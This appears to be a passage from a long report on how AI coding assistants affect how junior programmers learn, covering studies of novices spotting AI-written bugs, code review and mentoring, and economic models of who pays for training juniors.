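Marvin's players found out about each error immediately, but the first sign of a fault in the booking code may be two people arguing over a seat weeks later. A junior who traces the problem back may learn only to check the assistant's booking code more carefully, like the player who first learned to distrust small red circles. The same fault can let two customers use a discount code that should work only once, or let two people register the same username. Recognising it there takes an understanding of concurrency, meaning what can go wrong when several things happen at once,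 and that understanding applies whichever assistant wrote the code.

### Whether beginners notice

Beginners often can't tell what even a short function does. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students from introductory programming courses five short Python functions each, all written by Meta's Code Llama model. The students read a description of what each function should do and predicted its results for three inputs. Then they read the code, which might be wrong, and predicted what it would actually return.

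One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting and returned "dog" and "cat". Its comments accurately described every step, including the second reversal.

The students succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. Zi and colleagues attribute the failures partly to unfamiliar Python syntax and partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. They also found that students who weren't native English speakers faced extra difficulty. Code Llama is an old model, but its age matters little here because the study tested how well students read code.

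In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, eight participants, mostly the less experienced ones, said generated code was harder to follow when it didn't match what they expected, for instance because it used functions they didn't know or was more complex than what they would have written. Beginners are often surprised by correct code, so surprise is a less reliable sign of a mistake for them than for experienced programmers.

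Offering people a reward for finding errors doesn't solve the problem. According to the Stevens Institute of Technology, learners whose chatbot made mistakes had only about a 15% chance of reporting one, even though they had an incentive to do so and the means to check its answers. Most of them learned the wrong thing, and they averaged 25 to 30% on practice problems where they met such errors, compared with 60 to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

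In the follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, shorter answers helped learners notice logical errors. A chatbot that always said it was unsure led learners to accept fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on what they learned, and a warning on every answer doesn't help them decide which ones to check.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students spot easily from convincing explanations that are wrong. Spotting an error might strengthen learning, because the student spends more time on the question and confirms what they know. A convincing error teaches a false idea without the student noticing. The study did not test this assumption, but the Stevens results fit it.

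Experienced programmers also miss errors in AI-written code, according to earlier work cited in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025). They probably miss fewer than beginners do. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) conjectures that long practice in a programming language gives people an instinct for spotting things a model has made up, and so lets them use its suggestions much better than beginners can.

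### Practice at finding faults

Beginners do much better when they are told that the code is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students described a function in words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote it. If the code passed hidden tests, the software had the model add a small bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one, and checked that the altered code ran but failed a test. The student saw which test had failed and could edit the code or write a new description.

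When the first code a student received contained one of these planted bugs, 68% of students edited it by hand, and 92% of those got it working without asking the model again. The typical repair changed four characters. When the first code was wrong because of the student's own description or the model's own mistake, only 45% edited it, and 63% of those succeeded.

These rates look far better than those in Zi and colleagues' study, but the tests had already shown that the code contained mistakes, and the course had warned students that the model was likely to make them. Many students said the exercise was useful practice in reading and debugging code, but Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test what students could do afterwards.

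Dickey and colleagues tested this in an algorithms course at Purdue University with 220 students. Each of six homework assignments had one especially hard problem, chosen because ChatGPT consistently got it wrong. Half the working groups solved these problems themselves, and the other half had ChatGPT attempt them, then identified and explained its errors. The groups swapped roles halfway through the course.

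The two halves' scores did not differ significantly on either exam, or on exam questions built to resemble the homework. Students got higher homework marks while they were judging AI solutions, but the gain did not carry over to the exams. The hard problem was worth only 10 of the 100 points in each assignment, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The experiment gives no evidence that finding an AI's mistakes teaches more than solving the problem, and little reason to think it teaches less.

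The comparison was with students who did the hard work themselves. A junior who would otherwise accept the assistant's code unread has much more to gain from looking for faults. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who encountered more errors did better on debugging questions, though they had made most of those errors themselves.

Exercises like Dickey and colleagues' become harder to set as models improve, because a teacher has to keep finding problems that the current model gets wrong. The Auckland method avoids this difficulty by planting faults in correct code, so a course can switch to a better model without losing the practice. But every planted bug failed an existing test. Neither experiment gave students practice with a fault like the one in the theatre's booking function, which would have passed an ordinary test.

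## Code review as teaching, and what changes when an AI wrote the code

An experienced colleague reviewing the theatre's booking function might have asked what happens when two people press the button at the same time. Fixing the function would probably take that colleague less time than explaining the fault to the junior who submitted it. The extra time spent explaining is worthwhile only if the junior gets the next such function right.

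A good review gives the junior the reason for each correction. In return, the reviewer finds fewer faults in the junior's later work, gains a second person who can look after the booking system and, as Majors argued, understands the point better for having explained it. Review also benefits people who took no part in it. For *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) interviewed one of Google's first employees, who had introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, because later developers would learn from it.

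### A ten-minute walk

Reviewers don't always put in this effort, and small things can discourage them. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American online retailer. Two colleagues usually reviewed each change before it went live. On average, the engineers were 29 and had been with the company for 1.4 years, so many were still learning the job.

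Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because no desk near the team was free when somebody joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home. If sitting together had been producing extra feedback, the teams in one building should have lost more of it than the split teams.

While the offices were open, engineers on those teams received 23.9% more comments (about 1.9) on each program, the study's word for a submitted change. After the offices closed, the gap was 7.1%. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity cut feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per program. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so these teams probably hadn't just been doing work that needed more discussion.

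Reviewers wrote all these comments in the same online tool, wherever they sat. Sitting together seems to have made people more willing to ask questions, since engineers on the one-building teams asked 48% more follow-up questions while the offices were open. Having even one teammate in another building reduced feedback among those who still sat together, probably because the whole team then met online. A disproportionate share of the lost comments were useful, according to a program that Emanuel and colleagues trained on engineers' ratings. Young and newly hired engineers lost the most, and women lost 3.7 comments per program compared with 1.0 for men.

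Giving the feedback reduced senior engineers' own output. On teams that sat together, they wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the firm's main codebase, where engineers typically wrote about two. One senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

The teaching seems to have worked. After the firm required three office days a week, engineers who sat with their teammates were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams, a large difference when such bugs occurred in 3.5% of programs. For recent hires, the difference was 2.7 points. Engineers who had sat with their teams before the closure also wrote better code during it, when everyone was receiving similar feedback. This comparison is weaker, because Emanuel and colleagues had no data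 on code quality from before the closure, so these engineers may already have been better. But their advantage grew with the months they had spent sitting with their teams, as one would expect if it came from learning.

Other employers seem to have noticed. During the closure, 1.2% of the engineers from one-building teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of those from split teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the engineers from one-building teams had left, compared with about a sixth of those from split teams. The retailer had paid the two groups about the same.

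These results don't involve AI, but they are the best available evidence on how easily reviewers stop teaching. If being a ten-minute walk apart reduces feedback this much, a long queue of agent-written changes could plausibly reduce it too, whether or not the agent learned from the reviews.

### When the investment pays off

To put numbers on the complaint that correcting an assistant teaches it nothing, suppose a new junior needs four hours of a senior's review time a week, falling by 10% each month, while an agent needs two hours a week and never improves. These figures are only illustrative. After *t* months, the junior needs 4 × 0.9^*t* hours a week, which drops below two after about 6.6 months. That is within the six months to a year that Majors allows for a junior to become a net benefit.

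By then the senior has spent about 30 more hours on the junior than on the agent. The senior's total time on the junior doesn't fall below the total on the agent until month 17.

The result changes if the agent's need for review also falls, by 5% a month. This table gives the weekly hours of review in each month, with the total so far in brackets.

| Month | Junior | Agent that never improves | Agent that improves 5% a month |
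|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 (17) | 2.0 (9) | 2.0 (9) |
| 7 | 2.1 (90) | 2.0 (61) | 1.5 (52) |
| 12 | 1.3 (124) | 2.0 (104) | 1.1 (80) |
| 17 | 0.7 (144) | 2.0 (147) | 0.9 (101) |
| 24 | 0.4 (159) | 2.0 (208) | 0.6 (123) |

The junior now needs less weekly time than the agent only after about 13 months. The junior's total stays above the agent's, though both approach the same limit of about 173 hours. In this example, the junior's total eventually falls below the agent's only if the agent improves by less than 5% a month. At 3% a month, that happens in month 28.

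An assistant that learned would therefore weaken this case for juniors, contrary to what the original complaint might suggest. By this reasoning, engineers who want firms to keep teaching juniors should hope that the assistants don't improve. It doesn't matter whether the improvement comes from a new release or from the reviewer's corrections, which the TellOnce experiments suggest have had only a small effect so far. A better assistant would make reviewing a junior's code look like a worse investment to whoever pays for it, but it wouldn't change what the junior learns from the review.

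The result also depends heavily on how fast the junior improves. According to *How Google's Code Review Frequency Changes With Engineer Experience*, from Continuous Delivery 2.0, reviewers at Google wrote about 8 comments per 100 lines for new hires and 4.5 for people with three years' experience, a fall of only about 1.6% a month. At that rate, the junior would take about three and a half years to need less reviewer time per week than the fixed agent, and more than eight years to need less in total. However, comments per line are a poor measure of a reviewer's hours, and many of Google's new hires were not beginners.

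The example leaves out what the senior gets for the time. Two hours spent reviewing an agent's code may yield far more finished code than four spent reviewing a junior's, but a junior who becomes a senior will eventually do the reviewing. It also treats the junior and the agent as alternatives, although many juniors now submit code that an agent wrote.

### Reviewing code that nobody wrote

A reviewer used to be able to ask the author why a piece of code worked as it did. If an agent wrote it, there may be no person who had a reason for writing it that way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of the consequences in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They used a language model to label a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit discussions, then worked out by hand how the causes that practitioners described are connected.

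Agarwal and colleagues propose a theory that they say others should test, since it rests on what people wrote online about their work. In this theory, agents produce more code than reviewers can read carefully, so reviewers skim. The code also looks polished, which makes them less suspicious. A shallow review passes less knowledge from senior to junior and gives the reviewer less practice, so the next review is likely to be worse. Having an AI do the review removes the conversation between them, and one practitioner complained that such reviewers "rarely provide knowledge transfer suggestions". Others thought that reading agents' code closely was good training in spotting subtle bugs.

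They also studied public projects on GitHub, where the results are less gloomy. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual figure for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. The agents' code looks better reviewed than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and worse if they count as the author. For teaching, it makes more sense to count them as the author, because a junior who reads only their own agent's output has had no feedback from anyone who knows more.

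### Mentoring in Google Summer of Code

The fullest account of how AI-written work affects mentoring comes from open-source software. Google Summer of Code has paired newcomers with mentors in more than 1,000 organizations since 2005. Applicants often make a few small contributions to a project and then write a proposal. Mentors choose among the applicants, guide those they accept, review their code and decide whether they pass. Google pays the newcomers a stipend, and some later return as mentors.

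For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues screened every thread on the mentors' private mailing list from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to March 2026. They found 15 about AI and mentoring, the earliest from March 2025, with 194 replies from mentors in 25 organizations. Three of the researchers work at Google, which runs the program. In June and July 2026 the team interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen from 132 volunteers to include both AI enthusiasts and strong opponents. The team did not interview any newcomers, so the paper's findings about learning are what mentors saw or suspected, and newcomers might have described the same summer quite differently.

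Mentors had always judged newcomers by their work, but that work had become much weaker evidence of skill. Projects label some simple tasks as suitable for a first contribution, and completing one no longer showed that an applicant could program. One proposal still contained the chatbot's reply, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another mentor accepted an applicant because their proposal looked correct, and later found out that the applicant couldn't run basic commands or use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

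Asking questions did not always help. When one mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, they replied with AI-written answers. A newcomer told the same mentor that they could not submit more work until their AI allowance renewed. Another mentor recalled that reviews used to go much better because "you had an understanding of what the person was thinking". The same problem appeared in the experiments, where finished programs were a poor guide to what people could do unaided, but mentors have no supervised test to check this.

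Mentors made up for the missing evidence by checking more. Some had applicants write code on the spot in screen-sharing interviews. During the program, mentors could no longer assume that contributors had read the code they submitted. One described 5,000-line submissions that contributors expected back within two days. Mentors also had to enforce their organization's rules on AI and decide whether to fail people for breaking them. Several described this as policing, and it took time they would otherwise have spent teaching. Debugging alongside a contributor, which one mentor remembered as hard work that helped both of them grow, was among the activities at risk.

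One organization withdrew from the program because the AI-related work had become too much for it. "It is just not in our bandwidth," its mentor said. The project had fewer than ten regular contributors, and the mentor strictly banned AI. A single case can't show whether the ban made the burden worse, but a small team has few people to share it. If other mentors stop for the same reason, the program loses both them and the newcomers they might have trained to become mentors.

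AI did save mentors some work. It gave contributors quick first comments on their code, wrote introductory material, and summarised meetings and pull requests. One mentor, who used Copilot on larger changes, thought it much better than people at catching security problems and subtle bugs. Another found that it caught mistakes in syntax but missed project-specific logic. None of this helped mentors find out what a contributor understood.

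### Who wrote it, or who understands it

The organizations' rules on AI ranged from bans to active encouragement. Xing and colleagues think the more important difference was what mentors had to establish under each rule.

To enforce a rule about authorship, such as "no AI-written code", a mentor has to find out who wrote the code. The mentor with the strict ban called this "next to impossible". Emoji in the comments or an oversized pull request might raise suspicion, but people also write long pull requests. Even when contributors had to disclose their use of AI, one mentor ran extra tests on the disclosed code and estimated that this added 20 to 30% to the review time.

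A rule about understanding requires contributors to be able to explain the code they submit, whoever or whatever wrote it. One mentor who suspected AI use would ask contributors why they chose their approach and how they had tested it, and took it as a warning if they couldn't answer. A good reviewer would ask these questions anyway. They help the mentor learn whether the contributor has followed the rule, and they make the contributor think the code through. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, novices who had to explain code before inserting it were much better at repairing it later, which gives some independent reason to expect that these questions help contributors understand their code.

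Xing and colleagues base their preference for such rules on mentors' accounts, and did not compare how much people learned under each kind of rule. Their study also shows that contributors can get around rules about understanding by pasting the mentor's question into a chatbot. These rules probably work best in a live conversation, which takes more of a mentor's time than a written comment. Under AIM, the researchers' framework for choosing a rule, each organization therefore estimates how much checking its mentors can do before it decides how much AI to allow. No organization has yet completed a full cycle using the framework.

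A contributor's assistant that learned from corrections would not have solved the mentors' main problem. It might have spared them some bad code, and if it remembered a project's conventions, it would have been less likely to produce the oversized and badly fitting submissions they complained about. But those flaws were also among the few signs that a contributor had not read the code, so a better assistant would have made it even harder for mentors to tell which contributors understood their submissions.

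### The assistant as mentor

If seniors are short of time, perhaps juniors can learn from the assistant instead. Stannard, in *There Has Never Been a Better Time to be a Junior Developer*, calls this "Mentorship-as-a-Service" and thinks it lets ambitious juniors overtake seniors who refuse to adapt. Someone who wanted to learn CSS, the language that styles web pages, could build a layout system from scratch with a model's help. Stannard learned to run language models on a home computer and to write desktop applications this way.

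Stannard concedes that doing all of it by hand might have taught more, but says it would have taken so long that it would never have happened. For a side project, this is a good argument, since learning a little is better than learning nothing. But a junior's task at work often has to get done anyway, and without the assistant they would do it more slowly or ask a colleague. Stannard also had decades of programming experience, which helps a person notice when the model's explanation is wrong. The Stevens experiments showed that beginners do badly at this.

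Many engineers already use assistants this way. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They now took questions to its model, Claude, before asking colleagues, and one person estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions went to Claude. About half saw no change in how their team worked together. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. The respondents knew their employer, which sells Claude, could identify them, so this is weak evidence about how much anyone learned, but better evidence that they were asking Claude questions they used to ask colleagues.

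In Feng and colleagues' study of ten juniors and ten seniors, both groups thought an assistant was a good first stop for basic questions, such as what a function does, because it was always available and never irritated. One junior said the senior engineers were usually too busy for a thorough review. Both groups found an assistant less useful for questions about why the team had done something. As one junior put it, an AI can't supply the reason when it is "sitting in someone's head". Another junior used a model trained on the company's documents, but the documents were so sparse that the model sometimes made things up.

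Here an assistant's failure to learn does hurt the junior. An assistant that had learned the reasons for the team's decisions from the seniors' corrections and discussions could have answered some of those questions. Agent memory now makes this possible, as long as somebody states the reason where the agent can record it. One senior described asking juniors in reviews why they had chosen an approach and what they expected to see next, and agent memory would not replace that. The senior thought current models were too agreeable to do the same. A maker could change this by instructing the model differently, without the model learning anything from the user.

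### Preceptors

Russinovich and Hanselman, Microsoft executives writing in the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine, want both people and AI to teach beginners. They propose that firms pair beginners with trained senior engineers, called preceptors, on real product teams. The term comes from nursing. In *The AI Preceptorship Model with Scott Hanselman*, a Heavybit podcast episode, Hanselman explains that hospitals train certain nurses to teach new ones, and judge these preceptors by whether the new nurses become fully fledged.

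Russinovich and Hanselman want firms to hire beginners to produce the next seniors, and to accept that the beginners will reduce output at first. Each preceptor would teach three to five of them for at least a year, about half as many learners as a technical lead traditionally had. The learners would join their preceptor in prompting the agent, debugging its code and working out why its answer failed. The preceptor would say aloud the judgments that experienced people usually make without comment.

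The assistant would have a beginner mode that coaches learners with questions before it writes any code, quizzes them on the main decisions and tracks their strengths and weaknesses. Preceptors could read the chat logs to see where a learner was stuck. The logs would restore some of the evidence that the Summer of Code mentors had lost, because they show whether a learner asked how the code worked or only asked for the code.

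The seniors in Feng and colleagues' study tried something like this. In sessions of about twelve minutes, they read what juniors had typed to an agent during a debugging task, and could pick out those who were relying on it too much or had accepted a bad suggestion. Feng and colleagues recommend a lighter version, in which a junior submits two or three important prompts along with the code and a short explanation of the approach. They expect juniors to be uncomfortable showing every false start. A junior who knows a senior will read the log may also ask the embarrassing questions somewhere else.

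Nobody has yet published a trial of preceptors in software. Emanuel and colleagues' results make the idea plausible, since engineers who received more feedback from colleagues later wrote better code. The results also suggest how much of a preceptor's time it would take. If each new junior needs the four hours a week assumed earlier, a preceptor with five of them would at first spend half of a forty-hour week on reviews. The retailer encouraged its senior engineers to give feedback but did not reward them for the amount, because it feared they would write superficial comments. Judging preceptors by whether their learners become capable engineers avoids that problem, but the result takes years to appear, and by then the learner may be working for somebody else.

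## Why firms train juniors and when AI makes it unprofitable

A firm that gives its seniors time to teach has to recover the cost before the junior leaves. Most of the skills a junior programmer learns on the job, such as tracking down a race condition, are useful to any employer that writes software. Economists call these general skills. Knowing the quirks of one company's billing system is a firm-specific skill, which is no use to a rival.

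### Who pays for skills that any employer can use

The economist Gary Becker concluded in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) that in a competitive market, trainees pay for general training, the kind that is useful to many employers, themselves (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026, *Managing the Human Fallback*). They accept lower wages while they learn and earn higher ones afterwards. Suppose instead that a firm spends $50,000 teaching a junior, who is then worth $30,000 a year more to every employer in town. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer the junior almost all of the $30,000 as extra pay. The first firm has to match the offer or lose the engineer, and either way it never recovers its $50,000. A firm that expects this won't spend the money.

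Juniors have often paid for their training by doing simple work for less than it was worth. In *The AI Becker problem* (Silicon Continent), Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which more than covers the lawyer's salary. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) works out the best contract for someone training an apprentice who has no money and can leave at any time. Under that contract, the apprentice works for little or no pay and harder than is efficient.

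AI upsets this bargain by doing the simple work for almost nothing. In Becker's account, firms were already reluctant to train juniors because a rival could hire them once trained. Now juniors may not produce anything worth selling during their training either. Garicano calls this the "AI-Becker problem".

The law firm's case only partly fits software. A first-year lawyer earns money for the firm almost at once, while a junior engineer takes months to become worth their cost. The software firm therefore loses money on the junior at first and recovers it only if the junior stays and keeps producing more than they cost. The small bug fixes that juniors did reduced this early loss.

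### How long a senior should take to teach

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) modelled the bargain before AI could do much of the work. A senior teaches a junior who has no cash and can offer only what they produce in return. The junior can leave at any time and use what they have learned elsewhere. In the paper's 2013 draft, only the prospect of learning more keeps the junior from leaving. The senior therefore has to teach slowly, because a junior who had learned everything would leave.

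A simplified version of the model shows how slowly. Let a fully trained person produce 1 a year, let *r* be the annual rate at which people discount future income, and let training last *T* years. After *t* years, the junior can produce *x* a year. Leaving with that skill is worth *x*/*r* to them. Staying to the end is worth e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))/*r*, the value of producing 1 a year forever, reduced because they have to wait for it. The senior can teach only until leaving becomes as attractive as staying, which gives

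*x* = e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

During training the senior keeps everything the junior produces. Discounted back to the first day, that comes to

*T* × e^(−*rT*)

Longer training gives the senior more years of the junior's work, but the junior produces less in the early years because the senior has to hold back more knowledge. The senior gains the most in total when *T* = 1/*r*. The junior's output on the first day is then 1/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718), or about 37% of a fully trained person's. Garicano and Rayo call this the "1/e rule". The senior teaches the first 37% for free and the rest in exchange for work.

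Seniors at software companies don't teach by this formula, and few would admit to withholding knowledge. The model is more useful for showing that a senior can trade knowledge the junior doesn't have yet.

### The expertise leverage ratio

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add an AI that does all the work up to a certain level, the automation threshold. A junior below it has nothing to pay with. AI may also help experts, and so raise the output of a fully trained graduate. The effect on training depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

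ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI

If a graduate produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who just outperforms the AI, the senior would have taught the junior up to that novice's level for free anyway. The AI therefore doesn't replace any training the senior was charging for. Training lasts as long as before and is at least as profitable.

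If the ratio is below e, a junior with 37% of a graduate's output still can't outperform the AI. The senior has to give away more knowledge before the junior is useful, and so has less left to sell. In the simplified version, training then lasts ln(ratio)/*r* years instead of 1/*r*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The senior's total is the novice's output at the threshold multiplied by the length of training.

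The table works through some cases, with the value of training in the first row set at 100.

| Case | Graduate's output | Novice's output at the threshold | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 1 | 3 | Full | 100 |
| AI raises the bottom | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 69% of full | 94 |
| AI also raises the graduate | 5 | 1.5 | 3.33 | Full | 167 |
| AI nearly catches the graduate | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 18% of full | 41 |

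Training is safe in the first and third rows. At a ratio of 2 it is at risk because Garicano and Rayo's guarantee no longer holds, but in this example the firm loses only 6% of the value. A ratio below e doesn't make training unprofitable by itself. The loss grows quickly as the AI approaches the graduate's level, and a fixed cost can then end the training. If recruiting and setting up a junior costs 50 on this scale, the firm still hires in the second case but stops hiring in the last. Garicano (2025) likewise warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk of collapse is greatest when onboarding costs are high.

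In software, the largest of these costs is probably the seniors' time. The simplified version assumes teaching costs nothing, so a software firm would need a higher value than the table shows before hiring anyone.

An earlier version of Garicano and Rayo's paper divided a graduate's output by the AI's own output, and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an interview with Rayo, still describes the ratio that way. The newer version divides by the output of a novice using the AI, which can give a lower, less reassuring ratio. If the AI alone produces 1, a novice who can slightly improve on its work produces 1.2, and a graduate produces 3, the ratio is 3 by the old definition and 2.5 by the new one.

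Both numbers would be hard to measure for programmers. A firm can count the bug reports an agent closes, but it can't easily put a value on a senior's decision not to build something. The model is best used to understand which changes help or hurt juniors.

### An AI that stands still and one that improves

Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor (the work AI does alone) and the ceiling (what a fully trained person can do with AI's help). If the AI never improves, both stay fixed once firms have finished adopting it. If the ratio of ceiling to floor is then 3.33, firms can keep training juniors for as long as they like. If it is 2, training remains shorter than it used to be but doesn't get any shorter.

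Within a few years, an AI that keeps improving can change whether training is profitable. Suppose the ratio starts at 3.33, and the novice's output at the threshold rises by 20% a year while the graduate's rises by 10%. The ratio falls below e during the third year and is about 2.2 after five years. If the graduate's output rises faster instead, the ratio grows and training becomes more attractive. The effect therefore depends on whose output the AI raises faster, as well as on how fast the AI improves.

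Both have probably happened to some extent in programming. Agents that can finish a well-described, week-long task have raised the floor a great deal, and they have raised the ceiling by letting one experienced engineer direct far more work than before. Garicano expects the skill a person needs to supervise AI to keep rising, and argues that remedies should not assume it will stop.

As in the example of review hours, an assistant that never improves is therefore fairly good for juniors. What they learn from senior engineers will be as valuable next year as it is now. Juniors also have to expect it to stay valuable. Someone who expects AI to match a senior engineer before they become one has little reason to accept low pay and dull work on the way.

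An agent that learned a project's conventions from its user's corrections could do more of the small tasks in that project alone, which would raise the floor. The senior would also have to correct it less, which would raise the ceiling. New releases probably raise both much more.

Firms also have a reason to keep people skilled because somebody has to take over when the AI fails. Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides how much of its work should involve a person who is worse at it than the AI. Involving the person reduces output now but builds skill for later. They separate the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). In their model, a firm whose workers never leave involves its least skilled people most, because they gain the most from practice.

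Greater reliability weakens this motive because the firm needs its reserve less often. People also learn little from a system that never fails, but a firm is unlikely to use one that fails constantly. People can therefore get the most practice when the AI mostly works but sometimes fails. An assistant that stayed at that stage would keep giving firms a reason to train juniors, while one that became nearly perfect might not.

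### Passing knowledge from one generation to the next

Garicano and Rayo look at one senior and one junior. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, examines what happens to a whole economy when many firms replace beginners with machines.

In Ide's model, everyone spends about twenty years as a novice and then twenty as an expert. Production needs an expert and a set of routine tasks, which either novices or machines can do. Novices who do the tasks work alongside experts and pick up their tacit knowledge. Each novice also has an idea of their own, and their skill as an expert is that of the best expert they worked with or the quality of their own idea, whichever is higher.

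Automation reduces the number of experts a novice works with. Suppose experts' skills are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a novice works with three experts chosen at random, the best of them has a skill of 75 on average. With two, the best has a skill of 67 on average. The next generation of experts is then less skilled than it would have been, and the novices who learn from them also start from a lower point.

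An expert who replaces a novice with a machine saves money today but doesn't take into account the loss to the novice and to everyone the novice would later have taught. The novice might want to pay to be trained, but has no savings and can't borrow against knowledge, which a bank can't inspect or seize. Firms therefore automate more early-career work than is good for the economy as a whole.

Ide estimates the cost with a short formula. The annual growth rate of output per person falls, in percentage points, by

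100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

*g* is growth before the change, 2% a year, and *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. *T* is the twenty years spent at each stage, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which Ide puts at 65%. θ, set at 0.5, describes how widely experts differ in skill. If AI takes over 30% of the tasks, *a* × *x*² is about 0.127, and annual growth falls by 0.35 percentage points. If it takes over 5%, annual growth falls by 0.05 points.

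These losses accumulate. Ide combines the 30% case with a forecast that adopting AI will give a one-time productivity gain of 7%. Output is at first higher than it would have been without AI, but falls to the same level by 2055 and is about 14% lower by 2100. In the 5% case, a gain of 0.71% disappears by 2050, and output is 2.7% lower in 2100.

Ide says this is not a forecast. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives people in finding new ideas, which could easily outweigh a third of a point a year. It also assumes that colleagues at the same level don't learn from each other and that every entry-level task teaches something. Other plausible values for *x* and θ give losses from 0.006 to 0.54 points. The 5% case rests on a 2024 estimate of what firms could profitably automate, which now looks low for software. The formula describes the whole American economy, so it can't be used to estimate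 how many senior engineers the industry will be short of.

Ide also models firms bringing back the junior jobs after twenty years. Growth then recovers, but the economy never regains the knowledge it lost in the meantime. Output settles 0.36% below its old path in the cautious case. In the 30% case, the one-time gain almost exactly cancels the loss.

Under this mechanism, a tool that makes beginners cheaper to employ isn't necessarily harmful. In Ide's model, lowering the cost of supervising novices, rather than the cost of replacing them, leads experts to hire more novices and raises growth. A program that catches a junior's obvious mistakes before a senior reads the code would have this effect, as long as the firm uses the time saved to take on another junior.

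### When the expert can ask the AI

Ide's paper later covers AI co-pilots, which experts can consult. An expert with skill *q* who uses a co-pilot of skill *z* works at whichever level is higher, less the cost of using the co-pilot. Co-pilots help experts who learned too little when they were young, which offsets some of the damage from automation.

Co-pilots also weaken the reason to learn. Suppose hard work as a novice would raise someone's eventual skill from 2 to 5. Without AI, the effort adds 3 to the level they can work at. With a free co-pilot of skill 4, they could work at level 4 without the effort, so it adds only 1. If the co-pilot reaches 6, the effort adds nothing. Novices therefore become less keen to take places with experts, who also offer fewer of them because of automation.

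Ide first assumes that the AI co-pilot never improves. An economy whose experts are already highly skilled can carry on much as before, because learning from them still beats relying on the AI. In an economy with less knowledge, people may stop learning from one another. Output then settles at the level of the AI, because in the model neither the people nor the AI improve.

If the co-pilot improves, even highly skilled economies may eventually give up hands-on learning. That doesn't harm output if the AI keeps advancing faster than people would have. The worst case is an AI that improves quickly and then stops, because it would become good enough to discourage a generation from learning and then leave the economy growing more slowly than it would have without AI.

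This version of the original worry is more serious than the one about wasted corrections. A tool that had never been very good would do little harm, because people would go on learning. The harm comes when people expect the tool to keep improving and it doesn't. A student deciding today whether to study programming for seven years has to guess whether it will, and a shortage caused by wrong guesses would take years to correct.

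The result depends on the AI's advice being opaque. In the model, novices who work with an AI-assisted expert learn the expert's own skill but nothing of what the AI contributed. If they could learn that too, only the first generation would need the co-pilot, and the incentive to learn would survive. Coding assistants are only partly opaque. They explain their code when asked, and in several of the experiments the people who asked learned more, but many people don't ask. Ide's model also doesn't let novices use the co-pilot, whereas juniors now use coding assistants themselves.

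### Nine months instead of twenty-four

Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting writing tests before code, thinks AI has made juniors a better investment. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, he calls the period when a junior costs more than they produce the "valley of regret". He says it traditionally lasted 24 months, but juniors who use AI well get through it in nine, because they spend twenty minutes comparing options the AI has found instead of three hours looking for the right one.

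When the valley is shorter, fewer juniors also leave before it ends. If 20% leave each year, 36% have left after 24 months (1 − 0.8²) but only about 15% after nine months (1 − 0.8^0.75).

The arithmetic is right, and if anything it understates Beck's case. A junior who has just begun to produce more than they cost hasn't yet repaid the earlier losses. If their net contribution rises in a straight line, repaying those losses takes as long as it took to build them up. The firm then breaks even after 48 months in the traditional case, when 59% of juniors would have left, and after 18 months in the new one, when 28% would have left.

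It is also fairly robust to poaching. Juniors who become useful sooner will attract offers sooner, and in Emanuel and colleagues' study, engineers who had received more teaching left more often. But the share of juniors leaving each year would have to rise from 20% to about 45% before as many left within nine months as used to leave within 24 months.

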